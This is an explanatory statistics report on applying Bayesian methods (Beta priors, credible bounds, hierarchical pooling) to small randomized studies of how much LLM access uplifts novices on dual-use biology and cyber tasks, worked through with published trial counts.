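# Bayesian estimation of AI uplift from small studies

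## What does an uplift study measure, and why is its answer often unclear?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes people's performance on a task. This report covers studies of tasks that someone could misuse, such as producing a virus or breaking into a computer network, and of large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers give the models to one group, withhold them from another and compare the results. The groups are usually small and the tasks hard, so few people succeed in either group, and the data are often consistent with both no uplift and a large uplift. Bayesian analysis, a branch of statistics that describes uncertainty about a quantity with a probability distribution, is one way to report what such a study established.

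### The comparison

Researchers usually assign participants at random to one of two arms. People in the LLM arm may use LLMs and the internet, and people in the internet arm may use only the internet. Random assignment balances skill and motivation between the arms on average, so a difference in performance larger than chance would produce is evidence that the LLMs caused it. The task may be laboratory work, a written plan or a set of questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without LLMs on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer.

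The internet is the baseline because a would-be attacker already has it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argues that an AI system's usefulness should be measured against the most easily accessible alternative. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, likewise count only what a model adds to public tools (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They also used a third group that wrote an attack plan without the model and then revised it with the model, because the model may not help equally with improving a plan and writing one from scratch.

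Measured uplift depends on the baseline. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model) measures uplift relative to the tools available in 2023. A study whose comparison group could use today's free chatbots would probably find a smaller gain from the same model. Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Security Institute applies it to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. Here it means the change, positive or negative, that access to the AI system causes in people's performance.

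Developers want the result because their safety rules depend on it. According to Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have published frameworks that tie the release of a model to risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer has committed to act, for example by adding safeguards or holding a model back. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-1, covers a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The definition does not quantify "significantly". Governments also want to measure uplift. The AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* to find out how much AI access helps lower-skilled attackers.

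These decisions often depend on what a developer can rule out. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. They didn't need proof of such help first. To reassure a developer in that position, a study has to rule out a dangerous amount of uplift, which small studies do badly.

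### Risk ratio and risk difference

Suppose that 2 of 20 people in the internet arm complete a laboratory task, and 4 of 20 in the LLM arm. (The numbers are invented, and every definition below uses them.) The success rates are 10% and 20%. The risk ratio (RR) is the success rate in the LLM arm divided by the success rate in the internet arm:

RR = (4/20) ÷ (2/20) = 2

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio below 1 means people did worse with the models. The risk difference (RD) is the first rate minus the second, here 20% − 10% = 10 percentage points. The term "risk" comes from medicine, where researchers usually count illnesses or deaths.

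The same result can look quite different on the two measures. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift. That gain is a risk ratio of 2.5 if 10% of people succeed without the models, but 8.5 if only 2% do.

With so few successes, one person can change the risk ratio a great deal. One more success in the LLM arm, making 5 of 20, would raise the ratio from 2 to 2.5. One more in the internet arm instead, making 3 of 20, would lower it to 1.33. One fewer in the internet arm would raise it to 4, and with none there the ratio would be undefined, because it would require dividing by zero. A single contaminated sample could change the count by one. Each one-person change moves the risk difference by only 5 points, but that is half of the original 10.

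Harder tasks make this worse because they push the denominator, the comparison group's success rate, close to zero. But a task that most people can complete unaided leaves little room for uplift to appear. For this reason, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete.

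### P-values and confidence intervals

The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if a stated hypothesis, usually no uplift, were true. In the example, six of the 40 people succeeded. If the models made no difference, chance alone would put four or more of those six in the LLM arm about 33% of the time, so the p-value is 0.33. This calculation is the one-sided version of Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and this one is far higher. The p-value is not the probability that there is no uplift, because its calculation assumes that there is none.

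A confidence interval (CI) is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. In the example, a common approximation gives a 95% CI of 0.41 to 9.7 for the risk ratio. A ratio of 0.41 would mean the models cut people's success rate by more than half, and a ratio of 9.7 would mean they multiplied it by almost ten.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

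A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, the probability distribution for the uplift before the study's data come in. A simple choice for the example treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable in each arm, which also determines the prior for the ratio of the two rates. This choice is convenient but unrealistic for a very hard task, because it treats a 90% success rate as just as probable as a 9% one.

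The data enter the estimate through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results under each possible value of the unknown quantity. If the true success rate in the LLM arm were 20%, the chance of exactly 4 successes in 20 would be about 22%. It would be 1.3% if the true rate were 5%, and about 0.5% if it were 50%. The observed result is therefore roughly 16 times as probable under a rate of 20% as under a rate of 5%. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the posterior, the updated probability distribution for the uplift.

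Analysts can summarize one posterior in several ways. A credible interval (CrI) is a range that contains the uplift with a stated probability, given the statistical model, the prior and the data. In the example, the 95% credible interval for the risk ratio is 0.47 to 8.2. A credible upper bound is the value below which the uplift lies with a stated probability. The 95% bound here is 6.2, which is lower than the top of the interval because 5% of the probability lies above the bound and only 2.5% lies above the interval. An exceedance probability is the posterior probability that the uplift is above a stated threshold. The probability that the AI models help at all (a ratio above 1) is about 80%. If a developer had set its threshold at a tripling of success, the probability of exceeding it would be about 22%.

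The confidence interval (0.41 to 9.7) and the credible interval (0.47 to 8.2) look alike, and people often read the first as if it were the second. The 95% in a confidence interval describes the procedure. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio, which is fixed but unknown. The method doesn't give a probability that any particular interval contains it. With a credible interval, the 95% is the probability that the ratio lies inside this particular range. Most readers want that probability, but it depends on the prior, so someone who starts from a different prior will get a different interval from the same 40 people.

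### "Not shown" and "ruled out"

Statistical power is the probability that a study of a given size will produce a statistically significant result if the true effect is a given size. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026), a paper on newsletter experiments, explains that researchers commonly aim for 80%.

The invented study falls far short of that. Suppose that access to the models doubles people's success rate, from 10% to 20%. With 20 people in each arm, only about 11% of such studies would reach significance on Fisher's test, and the rest would find "no significant difference" despite the real effect. Reaching 80% power would take more than 300 participants.

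A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that it has 80% power to detect. For the 40-person study, with 10% succeeding on the internet alone, the models would have to raise success to about 48%, nearly a fivefold increase. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, and more emphasis on estimating the size of effects. The stricter level makes false positives less likely, but it lowers power further at the same study size.

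*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) notes that a failure to find an effect is informative only to the extent that the design could have found one. "No effect was shown" means that the data are compatible with no uplift. "An effect was ruled out" is a much stronger claim because it means that the data are incompatible with any uplift large enough to matter.

The example supports only the first claim, since its confidence interval contains 1 but also 3, 5 and 9. A far larger study, with 2,000 people and 200 successes in each arm, would also find no significant difference, but its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.83 to 1.20. A developer worried about a doubling could then reasonably set the worry aside, at least for that task and those models.

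This matters most where a safety rule includes a significance test. Gupta and colleagues read developers' frameworks as requiring "material" uplift, meaning uplift that is both statistically significant and of meaningful size. Under such a rule, a smaller study is less likely to find material uplift regardless of the model's capabilities, so a developer could stay below the threshold by recruiting too few people.

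### How small the studies are

Most real uplift studies are closer in size to the 40-person example than to the 4,000-person one. The table lists four public studies. OpenAI's trial, published in early 2024, tested GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time of publication. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial.

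| Study | Size | Make-up |
|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | 5 people in each arm |
| Anthropic, virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview | 33 | 28 people in three arms (6, 10 and 12), plus 5 runs by an AI system working alone |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 trial | 100 | 50 biology experts and 50 students |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 77 people in the LLM arm, 76 in the internet arm |

A study's reported sample size can overstate how much information it provides. The 33 in Anthropic's trial includes five entries that involved no human participant, and its internet-only arm had six people. Testing people in teams also reduces the number of results. An earlier RAND trial of attack planning compared 15 teams, so it had only 15 results to analyse, regardless of team size. RAND's cyber trial, with 157 participants, is about as large as the biggest laboratory study. Even Hong and colleagues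 called their trial underpowered, because far fewer people completed the tasks than they had planned for.

Larger trials are possible but slow. METR puts the cost of the 153-person trial at $1.9 million and reports that a trial on that scale took a team of four more than a year. But developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR sees a lack of skilled staff as a bigger constraint than money. Small studies will probably remain common, and many will end without a significant result.

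METR adds that policymakers want clean "yes/no" answers. After the invented study, a researcher could truthfully report that there was no significant difference, that the best single estimate was a doubling of success, or that there was a 22% chance of at least a tripling. A minister who heard only the first statement might worry less than one who heard only the last. What should researchers tell decision-makers when a small study is inconclusive?

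## How is a posterior for uplift calculated from a few successes?

After an inconclusive study, researchers can give a decision-maker a posterior for uplift, calculated from only the number of successes and participants in each arm. In a 2025 laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues counted 4 successes among 77 people in the LLM arm and 5 among 76 in the internet arm. The success rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, so the risk ratio was 0.79 and people with LLMs did slightly worse. With nine successes in total, chance could easily have produced that difference or hidden a real benefit.

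Analysts can get the posterior with a few lines of simulation code or with an approximation that needs only a calculator. The two methods give nearly the same result for these counts. Both need more care when an arm has no successes.

### A distribution for each success rate

Each arm has an unknown true success rate, θ, which is the share of people like the participants who would succeed under the same conditions. Before looking at the data, the analyst describes θ with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. The height of the curve Beta(a, b) is proportional to

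θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1)

and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is a flat line, the uniform prior from the invented 40-person example. Raising a shifts the curve towards 1, raising b shifts it towards 0, and raising both makes it narrower.

If y of n people succeed, the likelihood is proportional to θ^y × (1 − θ)^(n − y). Multiplying it by the prior simply adds the exponents, and the result is another Beta distribution. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, derive the rule:

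Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + successes, b + failures)

In the LLM arm, 4 successes and 73 failures update the Beta(1, 1) prior to Beta(5, 74). In the internet arm, 5 successes and 71 failures update it to Beta(6, 72). The posterior means are 5/79 (6.3%) for the LLM arm and 6/78 (7.7%) for the internet arm. Their 95% credible intervals, 2.1% to 12.6% and 2.9% to 14.5%, overlap almost entirely.

Both means are slightly higher than the observed rates because the prior pulls them towards its mean of 50%. As Sosa and colleagues show, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate, with weights in the ratio a + b to n. A uniform prior therefore has the same effect as adding two imaginary participants, one who succeeded and one who failed. They make little difference among 79, but in an arm of five real participants they would make up two of the seven.

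### From two rates to one ratio

Uplift is a comparison, so the analyst has to combine the two posteriors. The distribution of their ratio is hard to derive algebraically but easy to simulate. A computer draws one possible success rate for the LLM arm from Beta(5, 74) and one for the internet arm from Beta(6, 72), then divides the first by the second. Draws of 6% and 8% give a ratio of 0.75. The next pair might be 9% and 5%, which gives 1.8. After many thousands of pairs, the ratios closely approximate the posterior for the risk ratio.

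The share of drawn ratios above 1 is then the probability that the LLMs helped, and the ratio that 95% of the draws fall below is the 95% credible upper bound. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) includes short code that does this for two language models taking the same kind of test. The code uses 2,000 draws, which would leave a random error of about one percentage point on a probability near 36%. With 100,000 draws, the error shrinks to about 0.15 points and the calculation still finishes almost immediately.

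With 4 successes out of 77 in the LLM group and 5 out of 76 in the control group, the posterior median of the risk ratio is 0.81. The 95% credible interval is 0.24 to 2.7, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.2. The probability that the LLMs helped at all is about 36%, that they at least doubled the success rate about 7%, and that they at least tripled it about 2%.

The simulated ratios have a mean of 0.97 and a median of 0.81. The mean is higher because a few draws put the internet arm's success rate very close to zero, and dividing by such a small number produces a very large ratio. These draws raise the mean without moving the median much. Reporting only the mean would suggest almost no effect in either direction, so the median is the better single summary. Subtracting the success rates in each draw instead of dividing them gives the risk difference, which has a posterior mean of −1.4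 percentage points and a 95% upper bound of about 5 points.

Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 proof that Fisher's exact test, a significance test, is equivalent to a Beta analysis with a very conservative prior. For these counts, that prior adds one imaginary success to the internet arm and one imaginary failure to the LLM arm. The posterior probability that the LLMs did not help is then 0.759, the same as the one-sided p-value that Hong and colleagues published. Under uniform priors, which favor neither arm, the probability is 0.64.

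### The same answer by hand

The calculator method works with the natural logarithm of the risk ratio. On this scale a doubling (+0.693) and a halving (−0.693) are equally far from no effect, which is 0. The log ratio also follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, more closely than the ratio itself does. Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, give the classical formula for its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between repeated studies:

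SE = √(1/d₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/d₀ − 1/n₀)

Here d₁ and n₁ are the successes and participants in the LLM arm, and d₀ and n₀ are those in the internet arm. For the trial's counts:

log ratio = ln(0.0519 ÷ 0.0658) = −0.236

SE = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = √0.424 = 0.651

Suppose the analyst uses a flat prior, one that treats every value of the log ratio as equally probable. The posterior is then a normal distribution with mean −0.236 and standard deviation 0.651, and a table of the normal distribution supplies the rest:

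- **A ratio above 1.** The log of 1 is 0, which is 0.236 ÷ 0.651 = 0.36 standard deviations above the mean. About 36% of a normal distribution is higher than that.
- **A ratio above 2.** The log of 2 is 0.693, which is (0.693 + 0.236) ÷ 0.651 = 1.43 standard deviations above the mean. About 8% is higher.
- **The 95% upper bound.** This is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, at −0.236 + 1.645 × 0.651 = 0.835. Converting back from logs, e^0.835 = 2.3.

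| Risk ratio, 4 of 77 against 5 of 76 | Simulation, uniform prior on each rate | By hand, flat prior on the log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Probability above 1 | 36% | 36% |
| Probability above 2 | 7% | 8% |
| 95% upper bound | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 95% interval | 0.24 to 2.7 | 0.22 to 2.8 |

Hong and colleagues used a more refined method than the normal approximation and published a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. All three intervals support much the same conclusion. That agreement is slightly lucky, because the LLM arm had only four successes, and Möller and Ahrenfeldt warn that the normal approximation generally needs at least five people, or by some accounts ten, in every cell of the table.

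In the standard error formula, the two terms for successes, 1/4 and 1/5, add up to 0.45, while the two terms for participants subtract only 0.026. If a trial ten times as large, with 770 people in one arm and 760 in the other, had still produced 4 and 5 successes, its standard error would be 0.669, slightly larger than before. The larger trial would show much more precisely how rare success is, but it would not measure the ratio any better. When successes are this rare, their number determines how precisely a study can measure relative uplift, and recruiting more people helps only by producing more successes.

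An analyst who has real prior information can add it with one more formula. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the prior for the log ratio is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the posterior is also normal, with

mean = (m/s² + estimate/SE²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/SE²)

variance = 1 ÷ (1/s² + 1/SE²)

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, weighted by their precisions, which add to give the posterior's precision. *Bayesian additional evidence for decision making under small sample uncertainty* applies the same model to the log hazard ratio, a measure of how quickly events happen in two arms of a medical trial, and notes that the method works for any normally distributed estimate. The trial's counts give the estimate a precision of 1/0.424, or 2.36. An equally precise prior centred on no uplift would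 move the estimate halfway to zero, from −0.236 to −0.118, and reduce the standard deviation from 0.651 to 0.460. As s grows, the prior's precision approaches zero and the posterior approaches the flat-prior result.

"Flat" means different things in the two methods. A uniform prior on each success rate gives a 25% probability that the ratio is above 2 and the same probability that it is below one half. A flat prior on the log ratio makes a ratio between 1,000 and 2,000 as probable as one between 1 and 2. The difference hardly matters with nine successes, but it can matter a great deal when one arm has none.

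### When nobody succeeds

If ten people attempt a task and all fail, the observed success rate is 0%. The usual normal interval for a single rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n). When the observed rate is zero, the square root is also zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if ten failures proved that nobody could ever succeed.

Bowyer and colleagues found that the normal interval is too narrow even when the data are less extreme. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Credible intervals from a uniform prior contained it about as often as they should at every test size. They had an advantage in the main simulation, because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that was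 used as the prior. In further tests with mostly high or mostly low true rates, the credible intervals generally still contained the true rate at least as often as the normal ones. The Wilson interval, which is not Bayesian, also did well.

With a uniform prior, no successes among n people give the posterior Beta(1, n + 1), whose height at θ is (n + 1)(1 − θ)^n. The curve is highest at zero and falls steadily. The probability that the true rate is above some value b is (1 − b)^(n + 1). Setting this to 5% and solving for b gives the 95% credible upper bound:

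b = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

For ten people, 0.05^(1/11) is 0.762, so the bound is 23.8%. (Sosa and colleagues, who derive this formula, print 20.6% for the same case, but that is an arithmetical slip.)

The exact confidence bound is the highest true rate θ at which n failures in a row still have at least a 5% probability. The probability of n failures is (1 − θ)^n, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 25.9% for ten people. The uniform-prior bound has the same formula with n + 1 in place of n. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains that the two are close because the exact interval is essentially the uniform-prior interval with the prior information removed, which here means removing the prior's one imaginary failure.

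The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and it is accurate for samples of more than about 30 people.

| Result | Credible bound, uniform prior | Exact confidence bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 39% | 45% | 60% |
| 0 of 10 | 24% | 26% | 30% |
| 0 of 30 | 9.2% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 0 of 77 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.9% |

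A developer who wants more than 95% assurance can replace 0.05 in the formula with a smaller number. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for early trials of new treatments, prefers a full formula to the rule of three for this reason. At 99%, the credible bound for ten failures rises to 34%. Even if all ten people fail, the data are compatible with a task that one person in four could complete. Bringing the 95% bound down to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

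### Dividing by zero

Uplift is harder to estimate when nobody in the internet-only arm succeeds, which is quite likely if the researchers chose a task because novices fail it. The risk ratio is then undefined, and the formula for its standard error contains 1/0. The data can show that the internet-only success rate is low, but they cannot distinguish 1% from 0.01%, and the risk ratio depends on that difference.

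A Beta prior lets us calculate a risk ratio even when nobody in the internet arm succeeds, because it gives that arm a range of small positive success rates instead of zero. In the invented example, suppose 4 of 20 people succeeded in the LLM arm and none of 20 in the internet arm. With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(5, 17) and Beta(1, 21). The median risk ratio is about 6.7, with a 95% upper bound of about 93, and the probability that the LLMs helped is about 98%.

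Some of these numbers are more trustworthy than others. The 98% depends mainly on the data, because four successes against none is unlikely if the rates are equal. The bound of 93 depends heavily on how much probability the prior places on rates very close to zero, which no participant's result bears on directly. The mean of the ratio is infinite even with the prior. The risk difference is much easier to interpret in such a study. Its posterior mean is 18 percentage points, and the difference changes little if the true internet-only rate is 0.01% rather than 1%.

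Möller and Ahrenfeldt studied the opposite case, in which nobody in the treated group has the event, and compared several remedies. An old one adds 1 to each cell of the table. This avoids the zero but adds four participants who don't exist, so in a small study the interval is too narrow. They also tried a Bayesian regression with an extremely wide normal prior on its coefficients, including the log ratio. For 0 of 20 against 2 of 20, the upper end of its 95% interval was a ratio of 0.015, which would mean that the treatment prevented more than 98% of events. Two events in 40 people cannot support that claim. The data contained almost no information to keep the log ratio from drifting towards minus infinity, and the prior was too wide to prevent it, so a prior that seems to assume nothing can produce a very strong conclusion. Beta priors on the two rates gave an interval that reached above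 2, and Möller and Ahrenfeldt prefer that approach.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

These methods can be used even on the smallest public laboratory study, which had ten participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, along with the internet, and the other five to use only internet sources without AI. Everyone had about three days to insert a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria, get the bacteria to make proinsulin (the substance from which the body makes insulin) and prepare a sample for testing. People who failed could try a second time.

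On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT (the LLM arm) completed all the steps, compared with one of the five without it (the internet arm). Within two attempts, four people in the LLM arm and three in the internet arm had done so. A chemical test then found proinsulin in samples from three people in the LLM arm and two in the internet arm, so one person in each arm had completed every step without making a detectable product. The calculations in the table below use uniform priors for each outcome.

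| Outcome | LLM arm | Internet arm | Observed ratio | 95% credible interval | Probability above 1 | Probability above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed on first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 | 0.60 to 13.7 | 88% | 53% |
| Completed within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 | 0.55 to 3.4 | 73% | 14% |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 | 0.44 to 5.2 | 72% | 25% |

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded only that their results were consistent with uplift, and the posteriors support that caution. On the first attempt, the odds are about seven to one that ChatGPT helped, which leaves a 12% chance that it made no difference or did harm. There is also a 15% chance that it multiplied success at least fivefold. The 95% upper bound is a factor of 9.4, so the first-attempt result can exclude only larger gains with that confidence, and few decisions would depend on excluding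 those.

The prior also matters much more than it did with 153 people. It adds two imaginary participants to the five real ones in each arm, which pulls the median ratio on the first attempt down to 2.1 from the observed 3.0. The answer also depends on which outcome is reported. The chance of a doubling is even for success on the first attempt, but one in seven for completion within two attempts. Calculating a posterior doesn't prevent someone from choosing the more striking outcome after seeing the data.

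The upper bound is lower for completion within two attempts, at 2.8, largely because the ratio can't be large when many people succeed without the model. If 60% do, even a model that made everyone succeed would produce a ratio of only 1.67. Specialists also offered help to participants in both arms who got stuck, which made the task easier than it would have been for someone working alone, so Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating the internet arm's success rate as a true baseline. The low bound is therefore weak evidence that uplift would be small on harder tasks.

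## What did Bayesian analysis add to the largest laboratory trial?

The nine successes analysed so far come from one outcome of the trial by Hong and colleagues, the completion of all its core tasks. The trial also recorded how each person did on five tasks, and how far they got with the ones they failed. Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks at once. The probability that LLMs helped was about 36% from the nine successes alone, with uniform priors, and 77.8% for the core tasks under the model. But the upper bound on uplift, which matters most to a developer worried about misuse, hardly changed.

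### The trial

From June to August 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were science and engineering undergraduates, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions held over eight weeks. Staff provided equipment and materials but no technical instruction, so participants had to find suitable protocols and work out how to follow them.

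All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before the team randomly assigned them to the two arms. In the internet arm, firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The LLM arm could use the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and the team added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

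The first task, micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid), was a warm-up, and the fifth was to measure the amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample. Tasks 2 to 4, the core tasks, were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and the production of a harmless virus. They model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the team registered completion of all three core tasks as the primary outcome, the main result by which they would judge the trial.

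| Outcome | LLM arm (77 people) | Internet arm (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% CI) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
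| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The p-values are one-sided because the team tested only whether the LLM arm did better. None is below 0.05, although the LLM arm was ahead on four of the five tasks.

For the primary outcome, the team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per arm would be enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. At the much lower rates observed, Hong and colleagues estimated the power at roughly 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio is the odds of completion (successes divided by failures) in one arm divided by the odds in the other. Here an odds ratio of 2 would mean raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, so the trial would have missed a near doubling about two times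 in three.

Cell culture came closest to significance. Participants in the LLM arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average (95% CI one to 11 days). When the team counted only the 128 people who had kept closely to the study plan, the p-value fell from 0.059 to 0.025, so a modest change in who was counted made the result significant.

### Pooling the tasks

A hierarchical model estimates a separate effect of LLMs on each task and pulls all the estimates towards their common average, which statisticians call partial pooling. This is a compromise between analysing each task on its own and lumping the tasks together. Separate analyses would make each estimate very uncertain. Lumping the tasks together would give a more precise answer, but would require assuming that LLMs help equally with every task.

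The model that Hong and colleagues chose has three parts:

log odds of success = level for the task + LLM effect for the task + skill of the participant

The model applies the LLM effect only to people in the LLM arm. It uses odds because the same help changes the success rates of easy and hard tasks by different amounts. Multiplying the odds by 1.4 raises a 12% success rate to 16%, a risk ratio of about 1.3. It raises a 78% success rate only to 83%, a risk ratio of 1.07, because there is little room left for improvement. Pooling risk ratios could therefore understate how much the LLM helps with easy tasks.

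The model assumes that the five LLM effects come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation. The mean is the average effect across tasks, and the standard deviation is how much the effect varies between them. The model estimates both along with the individual effects. In practice, the other tasks supply the prior for each task, and the formula for combining a normal prior with an estimate gives roughly the same result as the full model.

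Molecular cloning is a good example because it was the only task on which the LLM arm did worse. Its odds ratio was 0.82, which is −0.20 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.43. Suppose that the average effect across tasks is 0.33, an odds ratio of 1.39, and that task effects vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. The pooled estimate for cloning is then

(0.33/0.3² − 0.20/0.43²) ÷ (1/0.3² + 1/0.43²) = 0.16

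or an odds ratio of 1.17. Partial pooling has turned an apparent disadvantage into a slight advantage. Cell culture moves the other way, from an odds ratio of 1.79 to 1.55. It moves less far because its estimate is more precise and was closer to the average to begin with. (This sketch leaves out the skill term and fixes two numbers that the full model estimates from the data.)

The model includes a skill term, which raises or lowers each participant's chances on every task, because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, we would expect about two people in each arm to manage both by chance. At least four people in the LLM arm and five in the internet arm managed both. Without the skill term, the analysis would treat five results from one person as if they came from five unrelated people, and would understate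 how often the same person succeeds at several tasks.

Hong and colleagues used "weakly informative" priors, which they describe as softly keeping the model's parameters within a reasonable range. Their methods section doesn't give the distributions, although the analysis code is public. The omission matters more than it would with plenty of data, because the model has to estimate the spread between tasks from only five tasks.

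The UK's AI Security Institute has built software that applies hierarchical models to tests of AI systems themselves. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue that partial pooling keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 results per test.

### Choosing among four models

Hong and colleagues fitted four models, with and without the skill term and with and without pooling across tasks, and compared them by leave-one-out cross-validation. In principle, this means hiding one result, fitting the model to all the others and finding the probability that the fitted model assigns to the hidden result, then repeating this for every result and adding up the logarithms of the probabilities. Scores closer to zero are better. They used a standard approximation that avoids refitting the model each time.

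With 153 people and five tasks, there were 765 results to predict. Dividing each score by 765 and undoing the logarithm gives the typical probability assigned to the actual result (a geometric mean).

| Model | Score | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Skill term, pooled tasks | −309.0 | 66.8% |
| Skill term, separate tasks | −310.8 | 66.6% |
| No skill term, pooled tasks | −362.7 | 62.2% |
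| No skill term, separate tasks | −364.9 | 62.1% |

The skill term clearly improved the predictions, but pooling the tasks predicted barely better than treating them separately. The team chose the model with both, which had the best score, but the case for pooling rests mostly on the judgement that these tasks are similar enough that results on one help estimate the effect on another.

Cross-validation also measures only how well a model predicts a missing result for a participant and a task that it already has data on. A safety team might want predictions about a task that nobody in the trial attempted, which cross-validation cannot check.

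### Why the estimate rose above 1

For the core sequence, the chosen model gave a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability that the ratio is above 1. Among the same 153 people, the observed ratio for completing all three tasks was 0.79.

The observed ratio depends on only the nine people who completed the core sequence. Active Site explains that the chance of completing the sequence is the product of the chances of completing each task, so one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially. If one more person in the LLM arm had finished and one fewer in the internet arm, the ratio would have been 1.23. The model uses all 279 task successes (150 in the LLM arm and 129 in the internet arm) to estimate how often people with and without LLMs would complete the core tasks in the long run. It attributes the shortfall in the actual count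 to chance.

Another explanation is also possible. Of the 14 people in the LLM arm who produced virus, only four also completed the other two core tasks, compared with five of nine in the internet arm. This difference may be due to chance, or LLMs may have helped some weaker participants complete one task without making them capable of the rest. In that case, single-task successes would exaggerate the effect on the whole sequence. A skill term that works the same way in both arms cannot represent that possibility, and nine completions of all three tasks are far too few to test it.

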